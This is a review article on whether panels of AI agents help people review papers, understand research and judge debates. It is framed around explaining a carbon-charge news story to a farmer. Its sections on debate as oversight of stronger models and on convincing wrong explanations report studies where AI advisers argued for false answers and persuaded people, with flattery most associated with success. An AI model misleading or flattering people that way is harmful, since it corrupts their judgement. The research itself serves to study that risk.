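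Gauntlet, the system that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, has five AI agents review the same paper on computer hardware separately. One reconstructs how the proposed mechanism works, one questions the choice of tests, and one checks the simulations. The system picks the other two from a library of about 90 expert personas to match the paper's topic.

A synthesiser then reads the paper and all five reviews, and writes a guide that covers the mechanism, why it works, what is weak about the evaluation and what the paper leaves out. The synthesiser's most important instruction is to preserve disagreements between reviewers instead of averaging them. Every agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5.

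Ten graduate students each analysed two recent papers under the same four headings, without help from language models. They had a week per paper and wrote about a paragraph per heading. Other members of the group, and in a few cases a senior researcher, compared each student's analysis with Gauntlet's. They preferred Gauntlet's in 15 of 20 comparisons and the student's in 4, with one tie. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

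| Criterion | Students | Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the mechanism | 3.80 | 4.60 |
| Depth of insight | 3.80 | 4.70 |
| Rigour of criticism | 3.65 | 4.75 |
| Appropriate confidence | 4.25 | 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 3.65 | 4.60 |

The judges knew which analysis came from a machine, because Gauntlet's texts were too uniform and complete for the researchers to disguise. The judges only had to read the abstract and introduction of each paper, so the accuracy score mostly reflects how convincing the description was.

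Aggarwal and colleagues separately tested whether the panel mattered. On 98 papers, they compared Gauntlet with the same model given either a one-sentence instruction or a detailed prompt to act as a sceptical computer architect. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair three times in random order. It chose the detailed persona over the short instruction on 89% of papers and Gauntlet over the detailed persona on 96%. Each step added just under 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

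Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to the multi-agent structure. But the pipeline makes at least six calls, compared with one for the persona, and they don't report trying to match tokens or length.

### Where Gauntlet lost to students

The cases where judges didn't prefer Gauntlet are more useful than the average scores because they show faults that a high total can hide.

In one case, Gauntlet confidently misinterpreted a paper's main contribution when listing the paper's weaknesses. The judge gave Gauntlet's review 22 points and the student's 17, and called Gauntlet's stronger, but clearly preferred the student's. This judge knew the subject, but others who had read only the introduction might have missed a similar mistake, so we can't tell from the study how often Gauntlet made them.

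In two more cases, Gauntlet described a mechanism correctly but didn't teach it. One description used undefined shorthand and pointed to the paper's figures, so readers couldn't follow it without the paper. The other gave only a general outline, while the student worked through every step and recalculated the published numbers. The students won narrowly, by 22 to 21 and by 24 to 23. The judges scored Gauntlet lower for accuracy in both cases, although its descriptions contained no errors, so a low accuracy score can reflect a lack of clarity.

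Gauntlet also listed too much. For one paper, it mixed trivial objections with a serious one, that nobody had validated the simulator, and the judge preferred the student's shorter list. In the tied comparison, it explained the hardware in detail but left out the software, so it couldn't explain where the paper's main speed-up came from.

All three faults would be more harmful in a supplement, because its readers don't have the expertise to work around them. For example, if a supplement covered eight gaps in no particular order, a farmer would have to search for the one about the February delivery.

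### Why the two studies may disagree

| | Havranek and Irsova | Aggarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Two debate tools | Five separate reviewers and a synthesiser |
| Panel against one model, judged by people | One model preferred | Not tested |
| Panel against one model, judged by Gemini | One of the panels preferred | Panel preferred |
| Length of the texts | Equal | No matching reported |
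| Papers reviewed | Economics meta-analyses | Computer hardware papers |
| People who judged | The paper's authors | Mostly graduate students in the field |

The studies may contradict each other less than their main results suggest. Gauntlet's 15 wins were against students. Only an AI judge, Gemini, compared it with a single model, and it preferred Gauntlet. When Havranek and Irsova gave Gemini the same three reports that the authors had ranked, it again preferred the panel, putting paper-workshop first, whereas the authors had preferred the single model. Expert readers might also have preferred the single persona to Gauntlet if they had compared the two.

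Length is another possible explanation, because a pipeline that collects five reviews has more material to include. Havranek and Irsova removed this advantage with a fixed-length template. The template may have hurt the panels, however, if fitting a long discussion into it made the synthesiser drop the best points.

The difference between discussion and independence fits the tendency of agents in debates to give up correct minority views. Gauntlet's design prevents that, and its synthesiser also reads the paper. Neither study isolates the effect of discussion, since nobody ran Gauntlet with discussion or paper-workshop without it.

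The benefit of a panel may also depend on the kind of paper. Gauntlet's lead over the single persona was largest on papers that combine several mechanisms. It was smallest on papers with one main idea, where extra reviewers only diluted the point and Gauntlet sometimes did worse. Meta-analyses follow a fairly standard method, so one careful reader may catch most of their possible errors. A news article about a trade rule is short, but the rule affects several fields, so the article falls somewhere between single-idea and multi-mechanism papers.

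Finally, authors and newcomers want different things. Authors can recognise a comment that is mistaken or that repeats something they have already considered. A student trying to understand an unfamiliar paper before a meeting may value a broad list of concerns that the author would find obvious. A supplement's readers are more like the student, so the people who judged Gauntlet represent them better, but the authors who judged the economics reports were better able to detect errors.

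An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving both groups the same texts, equal in length, from one model, separate reviewers and a discussion. Authors would mark the errors in each text, and newcomers would rank the texts after trying to explain the paper to someone else.

### Splitting a review among several agents

Liu tested another common reason for using a panel, that a model does better when it has fewer things to check. A guide on Anthropic's engineering blog recommends a separate call for each consideration. Liu used a program to write 300 memos, each assessing a credit application, and to plant inconsistencies in some of them. Each memo had to meet six requirements, for example that every mention of the applicant's income gave the same figure. A single agent checked all six in one call, while three agents on the same model checked two each, without roles or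 discussion. Because Liu knew where every defect was, both missed defects and false alarms could be counted.

The table also shows a third arrangement, in which the single agent reviewed the memo three times and a defect counted as found if the agent flagged it in any run. Each cell gives the share of defects caught, then the share of correct items wrongly flagged.

| Model | One agent | Team of three | One agent, three runs |
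|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 100.0% / 0.1% |

With the three weaker models, the team caught more defects than a single agent but also raised more false alarms. With the strongest model, a single agent already caught almost all the defects, so the team only added false alarms. *Balanced accuracy*, which gives both kinds of error equal weight, changed by at most 0.02 for any model, although the team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. Running one agent three times used about three times as many tokens as running it once, and its balanced accuracy matched or beat the team's on every model. This comparison is like-for-like only for the Claude models, because the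 repeated Qwen runs used a higher temperature.

Many of the added false alarms arose because an agent flagged a sentence that fell under another agent's requirement. On Sonnet 5.5, for example, the agent checking that income figures were consistent flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to the monthly income, which another agent was checking for correct sums. The single agent, which saw both requirements, didn't make this mistake. Liu then showed every agent the requirements that the others were checking. Sonnet's false-alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's from 2.5% to 1.3%, but the two Qwen models did not improve significantly.

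In a panel that explains news, the equivalent of a false alarm is an explanation of something that confuses nobody. Knowing what the other roles cover could stop a law agent from asking about prices merely because nothing in its own field explains them. Whether extra detection is worth the false alarms depends on how common the gaps are. Let *p* be the share of items that really have a problem, *w*<sub>M</sub> the cost of missing one, *w*<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm, and Δ*H* and Δ*F* the team's increases in problems caught and in false alarms. The team is better than the single agent if

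*w*<sub>M</sub> / *w*<sub>F</sub> > (Δ*F* / Δ*H*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For Haiku, Δ*F*/Δ*H* is about 0.22. If 2% of items have a problem, the right-hand side is 0.22 × 49, or about 11, so a missed problem would have to be at least eleven times as bad as a false alarm. For Qwen 9B the threshold is 38. Leaving a farmer with the wrong date may well be that much worse than adding a needless sentence. But at a 2% problem rate, Liu found that, for every ratio of the two harms tried, either a majority vote over three runs or the rule that any run can raise a flag had a lower expected loss than the team. Asking one model for its list of gaps three times and merging the lists is therefore an alternative to a panel that takes little compute.

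These memos had defects in 37% of items, and a program could verify every one. As with the error detection in Meta's experiments, an agent can check its claim against the document. The task doesn't test whether anyone can write up the findings well.

### Agents that have to defend their comments

If more reviewers produce more false alarms, one remedy is to have another agent challenge each comment. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a review system that does this. One agent reads a paper and writes criteria for judging it, such as whether the results include measures of error. A separate reviewer looks for weaknesses under each criterion. An "author" agent then searches the paper for evidence against each objection. The reviewer and the "author" agent argue for up to three rounds, and the system drops any objection whose support remains too weak. On average, 40% of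 objections survive. The system ranks these by how often conference organisers mention that kind of weakness in their final decisions.

For example, twelve reviewers raised 36 objections to a paper on models of antibodies. One complained that the paper hadn't tried other ways of training the model. The author agent pointed to the paper's justification and experiments and argued that not trying everything isn't a design flaw. The system dropped that objection. In the end, 14 of the 36 objections remained.

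DIAGPaper scored 50.2 on a measure of overlap with comments that human reviewers had made and conference organisers had accepted as valid. A single GPT-4o scored 46.2. Without the author agent, which tests objections against the text, DIAGPaper scored 45.2, so its lead over the single model depended on that testing. Removing either the criteria written for each paper or the ranking step lowered its score by less than two points.

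This is good evidence for exchanges in which one agent makes a claim about a document and another checks whether the document supports it. It is weaker evidence about questions between experts, because a reader's confusion isn't a claim that can be checked against the article.

In the same tests, MARG had a lower overlap score than GPT-4o on both collections of papers. But MARG's precision, recall and overlap score on one collection match GPT-4o's on the other to two decimal places. One set of scores was probably copied by mistake, so the comparison is unreliable.

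The overlap score also penalises valid comments that no human reviewer made. Zou and colleagues therefore asked three senior doctoral students to judge 50 such comments from several systems. The students accepted 88.9% of DIAGPaper's as valid, the same share as for a single-agent system, and 71.4% of GPT-4o's. But they considered only 67.8% of DIAGPaper's comments realistic to act on, compared with 85.7% of GPT-4o's. With roughly ten comments per system, one comment changes a percentage by about ten points. Most of DIAGPaper's rejected comments called for too much work, such as large extra experiments. Arguing with the author agent removed objections that the paper answered, but not unreasonable ones.

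Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, gave their panel a fuller discussion. RoundtableReview has six reviewers, among them an academic expert, an industry manager and a technical expert. All run on the same model, GLM-5.2, but each looks up different material, such as research papers, patents or code. Each reviewer first works alone and writes at most three comments, then labels the others' comments. To counter conformity, a reviewer may agree with at most five comments and must disagree with at least three. A comment is discarded if at least three of the five other reviewers oppose it. Otherwise, its writer can keep, revise or withdraw it. After a weighted vote, a chair that took no part in the discussion writes the report.

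Such a quota can also create disagreement where none exists. In a panel that looks for comprehension gaps, a reviewer who must object to three questions might reject ones that a farmer would ask.

Zhou and colleagues had raters compare papers revised in response to the reviews, rather than the reviews themselves. Two AI systems that write research papers, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each drafted and revised 40 papers. The RoundtableReview panel gave about four comments per paper, while GLM-5.2 working alone gave 15 to 18. Three people compared revised versions of six papers from each writing system. For the ARIS papers, they preferred the version revised after the panel's review in 14 of 18 comparisons and the version revised after GLM-5.2's review in two.

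This is the clearest case of people preferring a panel's result to the same model's result alone, but the panel also had access to outside sources and gave fewer comments, and either difference might explain the preference. When Zhou and colleagues removed the discussion and kept the six separate reviews, AI judges rated PaperOrchestra's papers clearly lower, but the effect on ARIS's papers was inconsistent.

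### How far AI judges can be trusted

Several of these studies had people and AI judges assess similar texts, and the two often disagreed.

| Comparison | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass against debate tools (Havranek and Irsova) | Single pass first | Gemini put paper-workshop first |
| Journal referee's report against AI reports (Havranek and Irsova) | Usually put the referee's report first | Almost always put it last |
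| Panel against one model, papers by ARIS (Zhou and colleagues) | Panel 78%, one model 11% | One model ahead with two judges, level with the third |
| STORM against the other search system, organisation (Shao and colleagues) | 4.00 against 3.25 out of 7 | 4.82 against 4.79 out of 5 |

Compared with people, Gemini overrated a panel in the economics study, while the AI judges in the RoundtableReview study underrated one. So a researcher can't correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from the panel's score.

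STORM's judge, a small model called Prometheus, was also poor at telling good texts from bad ones. It gave its highest mark for organisation, 4.87, to a version of STORM that skipped the outline, although those articles contained only about half as many of the names and places in the human-written version. Nearly every system scored above 4.2 for organisation, which left little room for real differences to show.

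Some of the disagreement with people may have causes other than poor judging by the AI. The journal referees had probably commented on an earlier draft, so their points could look pointless to a judge that compares them with the finished paper. Authors were recalling these reports and may have felt generous towards a referee whose journal later published them. In the RoundtableReview study, the people saw six papers from each writing system and the AI judges saw all 40.

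Aggarwal and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. They also list known biases towards texts in a particular position in the pair, longer texts, and texts written by a model like the judge. Running every comparison in both orders reduces the position bias, and using a judge from a different company reduces the bias towards similar models. But Havranek and Irsova had equalised length, and Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, still reversed the authors' ranking, so these biases don't explain the reversal.

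An AI judge can agree with people on 80% of pairs and still pick the wrong winner overall. Suppose people prefer the single model's text to the panel's in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on 20 pairs. If it disagrees at the same rate whichever text people preferred, it prefers the single model's text in 56 pairs, and the winner is the same. If all 20 are pairs in which people preferred the single model's text, the judge prefers that text in only 40, and the panel wins. A bias toward something that panels produce, such as many separate points, would have this effect. Researchers who want to use an AI judge should therefore check that it picks the same winner as people when it compares panels' texts with a single model's.

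Human ratings are not a firm standard either. Researchers measure agreement between raters with statistics that are 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement among the three people who compared the papers revised after RoundtableReview's comments was 0.087, barely above chance. Among the Wikipedia editors it was between 0.22 and 0.39, depending on the criterion. Low agreement can mean careless rating, but it can also mean that readers want different things, which is the assumption behind giving a panel several reader roles. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which people overlooked planted factual errors and gave too much credit to texts that were dense or sounded authoritative.

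### Summaries of medical research for the public

The task closest to writing a supplement is explaining medical research to people outside medicine. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared one model with a pipeline of nine agents on this task. A director sets guidelines, an analyst extracts the key information and a simplifier writes a first version. Other agents then work on metaphors and terminology, and a proofreader makes the final check. The agents pass the text along without debating it. The single model and all nine agents run on DeepSeek-V3.

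The researchers drew 100 texts from each of five collections and used two automatic scores. *ROUGE-L* measures how much wording a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference written by people. *SARI*, which also uses references, measures whether a simplified text adds, keeps and deletes the right words. The table averages both scores over the five collections.

| Method | ROUGE-L | SARI |
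|---|---|---|
| One model, basic request | 31.7 | 37.4 |
| One model, detailed guidelines | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One model, guidelines and two worked examples | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Nine agents | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| BART-CNN, an older model trained on each collection | 47.4 | 42.3 |

The nine agents did about as well as one model given a basic request. The prompt with two worked examples beat them on nine of the ten combinations of collection and score, mostly by small margins. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for reasoning questions, where one worked example helped more than a discussion among three agents.

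BART-CNN, the older model, has a large lead because both scores count words shared with the reference summary, and it had learned how those summaries are phrased by training on pairs from the same collections. The agent that works on metaphors has almost no chance of raising either score. An analogy that makes a drug trial clear to a patient would usually lower them, because the reference summary is unlikely to contain the same one.

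## Studies of people who read or steer the discussion

Most panels described so far end with a synthesiser, but a system can instead let people read the discussion or take part in it. A farmer could then see why the finance agent expects importers to raise their prices, and ask the law agent about the February delivery. The farmer would see reasons that a synthesiser might drop, but would also have more to read and need to work out which points matter.

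### Agents that comment beside a research paper

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, built a program that displays a research paper with AI agents beside it. For each section, the program shows the reader a question that needs judgement, such as what the findings imply for future research. The reader writes an answer, agents from different academic disciplines criticise it and add their own answers, and the reader then revises.

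Over two weeks, 46 students read six papers and answered at least 18 questions. All either had no training in critical reading or rated their skill as average at best. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | People | Response to each answer | Gain in critical thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 16 | A fixed reminder to revise | Not significant |
| One agent | 15 | Comments from one discipline, always the same and never the reader's own | 1.18 standard deviations |
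| Three agents | 15 | Comments from three disciplines that a model picked to suit the section | 1.28 standard deviations |

The gains were measured with tests before and after the two weeks. In each test, everyone answered set questions about a paper. Four doctoral students scored the answers for qualities such as use of evidence and attention to assumptions, without knowing which test an answer came from.

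Comments from agents helped more than a fixed reminder. Because the reminder wasn't tailored to what the reader had written, part of the gain may come from getting any specific feedback.

One agent and three agents did not differ significantly. But with 15 people per group, a rule of thumb for sample sizes suggests that a comparison of final scores would reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either.

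Fang and colleagues also acknowledge a *confound*, a second difference between the groups that could affect the result. The three agents had disciplines chosen to fit each section, while the single agent kept one discipline from outside the reader's field. The groups tied, but the better-fitting disciplines may have hidden a disadvantage of reading three sets of comments. A fairer test would give the single agent the same three disciplines and ask it to comment from each.

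The three agents also worked in parallel and never replied to one another, so the study compares one expert with several separate experts and offers no evidence about discussion.

The number of agents did change how people read. With three agents, 12 of 15 readers never highlighted or commented on the paper, compared with 4 of 15 with one agent. Instead, they rated the agents' comments and checked their references. Four of the 15 readers with three agents complained of nitpicking, and one said all the feedback came in a "Yes, but" format. Nobody with one agent complained of nitpicking, although the prompt was the same. Three objections in a row can make a reader feel that no answer is good enough, even though each may be a useful correction on its own.

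### Choosing which experts speak

*Perspectra* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the disciplines, whereas a model chose them in Fang and colleagues' program. Perspectra is a forum whose members are AI agents with different research backgrounds and their own collections of papers. The user enters a research idea, and the agents open threads about it. The user can then reply, call in experts by name, ask one to agree or disagree, or start a new thread. A map of the discussion labels each post, for example as a claim, a question or a rebuttal.

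Eighteen researchers, from undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, each developed one proposal with Perspectra and another in an ordinary group chat with several agents. They spent 30 minutes on each, and half started with the chat. The agents in the chat could also search for papers, but users couldn't choose which agent answered.

Participants revised their proposals an average of 5.35 times with the forum and 2.19 times with the group chat. When using the group chat, one participant pasted in seven passages that the agents had written. With the forum, the same participant wrote short notes of their own, such as a reminder to separate robot teams with specialised roles from teams of identical robots.

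Two researchers sorted the users' messages into 13 kinds. Messages about research methods made up 15.6% of forum messages (about ten) and 4.8% of chat messages (about three). Messages exploring alternatives made up 12.5% (about eight) and 1.6% (about one). Liu and colleagues interpret this as more critical thinking in the forum. The counts are small enough that a few active participants could account for the gap. With 13 comparisons, one difference could also reach significance by chance.

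According to the abstract, the forum drew more interdisciplinary replies than the group chat. But the figures in the results section compare replies within the forum. When the user called in an expert by name, 7 of 12 replies (58.3%) were interdisciplinary, compared with 16 of 39 (41.0%) when they didn't. That is too few replies to show a difference.

GPT-5 scored the proposals as improving more in clarity and feasibility with the forum, but its scores showed no significant difference overall. Liu and colleagues don't take these scores as proof of better proposals.

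Both systems had several agents, so the study can't show that many agents are better than one. It also can't show which feature of the forum mattered. The forum's agents could rebut one another, while the chat's agents weren't instructed to. The researchers asked participants to try every feature at least once, and the forum had more features, so that request alone would produce more activity in the forum. Some participants preferred the chat for quick factual questions because the forum gave them so much to read first.

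### People who want agents to disagree

Six of the Perspectra participants valued the disagreement among the forum's agents. One said of agents that keep agreeing, "I didn't really learn anything new". Interviews at a large technology company suggest that people find it harder to accept disagreement from AI agents than to ask for it.

In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees in jobs such as software engineering, design and compliance. Each brought a real problem from work and discussed it with three GPT-4 agents in the roles of designer, engineer and machine-learning researcher. A fourth agent could summarise the conversation.

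The employees said they valued colleagues who challenged them and wanted the same from the agents. Yet they trusted the agents mostly when the suggestions matched ideas they already had, and they wanted sources or an explanation for unfamiliar ones. They could judge a colleague's unwelcome opinion by that person's experience and motives. One data scientist said she couldn't do this with a language model because she didn't know what had shaped its answer.

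Readers may also dismiss the most useful points made by a panel that explains news, because those are the points they haven't thought of. A farmer who believes that fertiliser ordered in autumn is exempt from the carbon charge may dismiss an agent that says otherwise. The agent is more likely to persuade the farmer if it quotes the article's sentence about the import date.

Nearly every participant spent more than half of the conversation with a single agent. This was partly because the system was designed to let the agent with the highest confidence score speak next. One participant felt "stuck with a designer" and had to ask for the other agents. Another worried that three perspectives could make a solution look complete even when no agent represented someone affected by it.

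The study had no comparison condition. It also can't show how people react to agents that really disagree, because the researchers told the agents to build on one another's answers in a "yes, and" style, which kept disagreement to a minimum. The conversations date from the summer of 2024, so the agents ran on a model that is now old.

### Where readers look when agents debate

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tracked readers' eyes because people can say they welcome opposing views and still skim past them. Each participant explored four controversial topics through a debate among several AI personas and four others through a search system that showed evidence for and against. The researchers measured how much attention participants gave to text that contradicted their own view, and asked for their opinion before and after each topic.

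The debate did not draw significantly more attention to opposing views or change people's opinions more than the search system did. Adavi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that debate reduced people's bias towards their own beliefs, but the main comparison doesn't support that.

The debate did help one group, people with a strong general tendency to seek confirmation. They looked less at opposing views than others did, but this difference was smaller when they read the debate. The debate was less effective at drawing attention to opposing views among people who already knew the topic well. In interviews, these people said they lost interest when later rounds offered little of substance.

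Eye movements are also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues point out that the debate was conversational and contained less information per line, so readers may have needed less time to take in the same point. A reader may look at a sentence for a long time because it is interesting or because it makes no sense.

### Debates that a person has to judge

Other studies test whether a debate helps people decide what is true. They grew out of work on supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. The judge's verdict can be right or wrong, unlike a reader's opinion on a controversial topic.

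The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote a convincing case for a correct answer and another for a wrong one. These arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text choose between the two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

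Later work was more positive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. According to the summary in *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), weaker judges, some of them language models, reached 76% accuracy with debate, significantly higher than with a single adviser.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Debate helps judges less when they can see the evidence themselves, so the debaters may help more by finding relevant passages than by exposing bad reasoning. Readers of a news article already have the article, so they would gain most from agents that had read other sources, such as the regulation behind the carbon charge.

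### A debate against one adviser

The clearest test with people is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict, which was wrong about half the time. All the AI advisers had reference sources to cite.

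Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the session to 70.1% after it with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. Debate had a clear advantage of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views. Its 4.7-point advantage for the sceptics could be due to chance. Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

The average for one adviser does not show the large difference between advisers who argued for the truth and those who argued for a falsehood. Rahman and colleagues report separate figures for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first opinion. The last two rows of this table come from combining those figures.

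| Help | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser who argued for the truth | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser who argued for a falsehood | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A truthful adviser helped much more than a debate, and a false one did great damage. If an adviser is right with probability *a*, the judge's expected accuracy is

0.839*a* + 0.374(1 − *a*),

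which equals the 70.1% from debate when *a* is about 0.70. An adviser who is right more often than that should therefore help people more than a debate does. This is a rough estimate, because a real adviser makes most of its mistakes on difficult claims, and there the judge may be less able to notice them.

A debate gives a false answer as much space as a true one, which is an acceptable drawback when the reader can't tell whether to trust the adviser. Readers can more safely trust most statements in a news supplement, but they may benefit from seeing both arguments on a disputed point, such as who pays for the February delivery.

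### AI judges in place of people

Because experiments with people are expensive, researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argue for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the same setup without the critic.

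The critic raised the judge's score, which averages F1 for correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges that stopped accepting wrong solutions. For example, a critic might supply an input that makes the proposed program fail, and the judge can check it.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions for a gain. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, as in the debate benefit condition, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges summarised objections as if they were testimony and checked the solution less often than they did without a critic. This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

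Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, made no measurable difference, so one independent criticism was enough. This is further evidence that the back-and-forth adds little on tasks where the answer can be checked.

A model can match people's average accuracy without judging as they do. In a second study, Rahman and colleagues gave the COVID-19 debates to AI judges. These scored 69.8%, close to people's 70.1%, but judges with personas that imitated the human participants scored 78.5%. If the personas had reproduced the participants' judgement, their score should have been close to the participants' own. A language model also learned facts about COVID-19 in training that the people it imitates may not know.

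### Convincing wrong explanations

The 37.4% in the COVID-19 study is far below the 60.9% that the same judges managed before the adviser spoke. Other research has found similar harm. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online checked claims with explanations from a language model or with passages from a search engine. They relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw nothing, and retrieved passages were safer.

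*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others.

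When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive. People started with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

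A conversation also persuaded people much more than a one-line hint that gave the same answer. Flattery was the strategy most often associated with successful persuasion. AI advisers with a record of mostly good advice persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The lively exchange that makes a discussion pleasant to read may therefore also make its errors more convincing.

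News readers rarely get quick feedback on whether they have understood an explanation correctly. A farmer who accepts a wrong explanation of the carbon charge in December may not find out until the invoice arrives in February, and may never connect the invoice to the explanation.

These experiments used one assistant, and a panel could be better or worse. Disagreement among agents would show the reader that a point is uncertain. But if three agents agree, the reader may count them as three independent opinions, although they are copies of one model. One participant in Adavi and colleagues' study said that when the agents reinforced a view she had no time to check, she felt pushed to take their word for it. A system can reduce the risk that readers trust the agents too much by linking each claim to its source and saying that all the agents run on the same model.

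### How rarely these studies test understanding

The studies of debate measure whether people reach the right verdict. This comes closer to measuring understanding than counting revisions or messages does, but a judge can choose the right side because that side cited more sources, and still be unable to explain why it is right. A critical-thinking score has a similar limit, since a reader could question the assumptions behind the carbon charge well while wrongly believing that farmers buy the certificates themselves.

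Fang and colleagues' study contains a hint that more agents could even hurt understanding. After the two weeks, they asked readers in an open question which skills had improved. Eight of the 15 readers with three agents mentioned analysis, compared with two of the 15 with one agent. But only one reader with three agents mentioned comprehension, compared with six with one agent and six of the 16 without agents. These numbers are small, and readers didn't have to list every skill, but the pattern fits the finding that most readers with three agents stopped marking up the paper.

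Two recent studies tried to measure what people took from a discussion. In one, *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), people watched AI-generated debates in the form of Japanese rap battles. They listed 254 opinions and points of discussion before watching and 247 new ones afterwards. The increase was largest among people who knew least about the topic beforehand. The count can't show whether a plain list of arguments would have prompted as many new points, or whether people understood the arguments they listed.

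*How Different, or Different How?* (2026) uses a more demanding measure. Sixty-three people talked with a system that presented views other than their own on whether hunting should be legal. Afterwards they did a written reconstruction task, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 for a bare assertion to 3 for two or more distinct reasons. The experiment compared two ways of choosing which view to present and didn't use a panel, but the same scoring would suit one. A farmer who writes that the price will rise would get 0, and one who adds that the importer owes the charge and that farmers can't easily buy less fertiliser would get 3.

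Ouyang's quiz tested whether people understood a news article, but they saw the finished supplement, not the agents' messages. An experiment could give one group the tariff discussion and another the supplement written from it, with the same reading time, then ask each person what a farmer with a February delivery should expect to pay.
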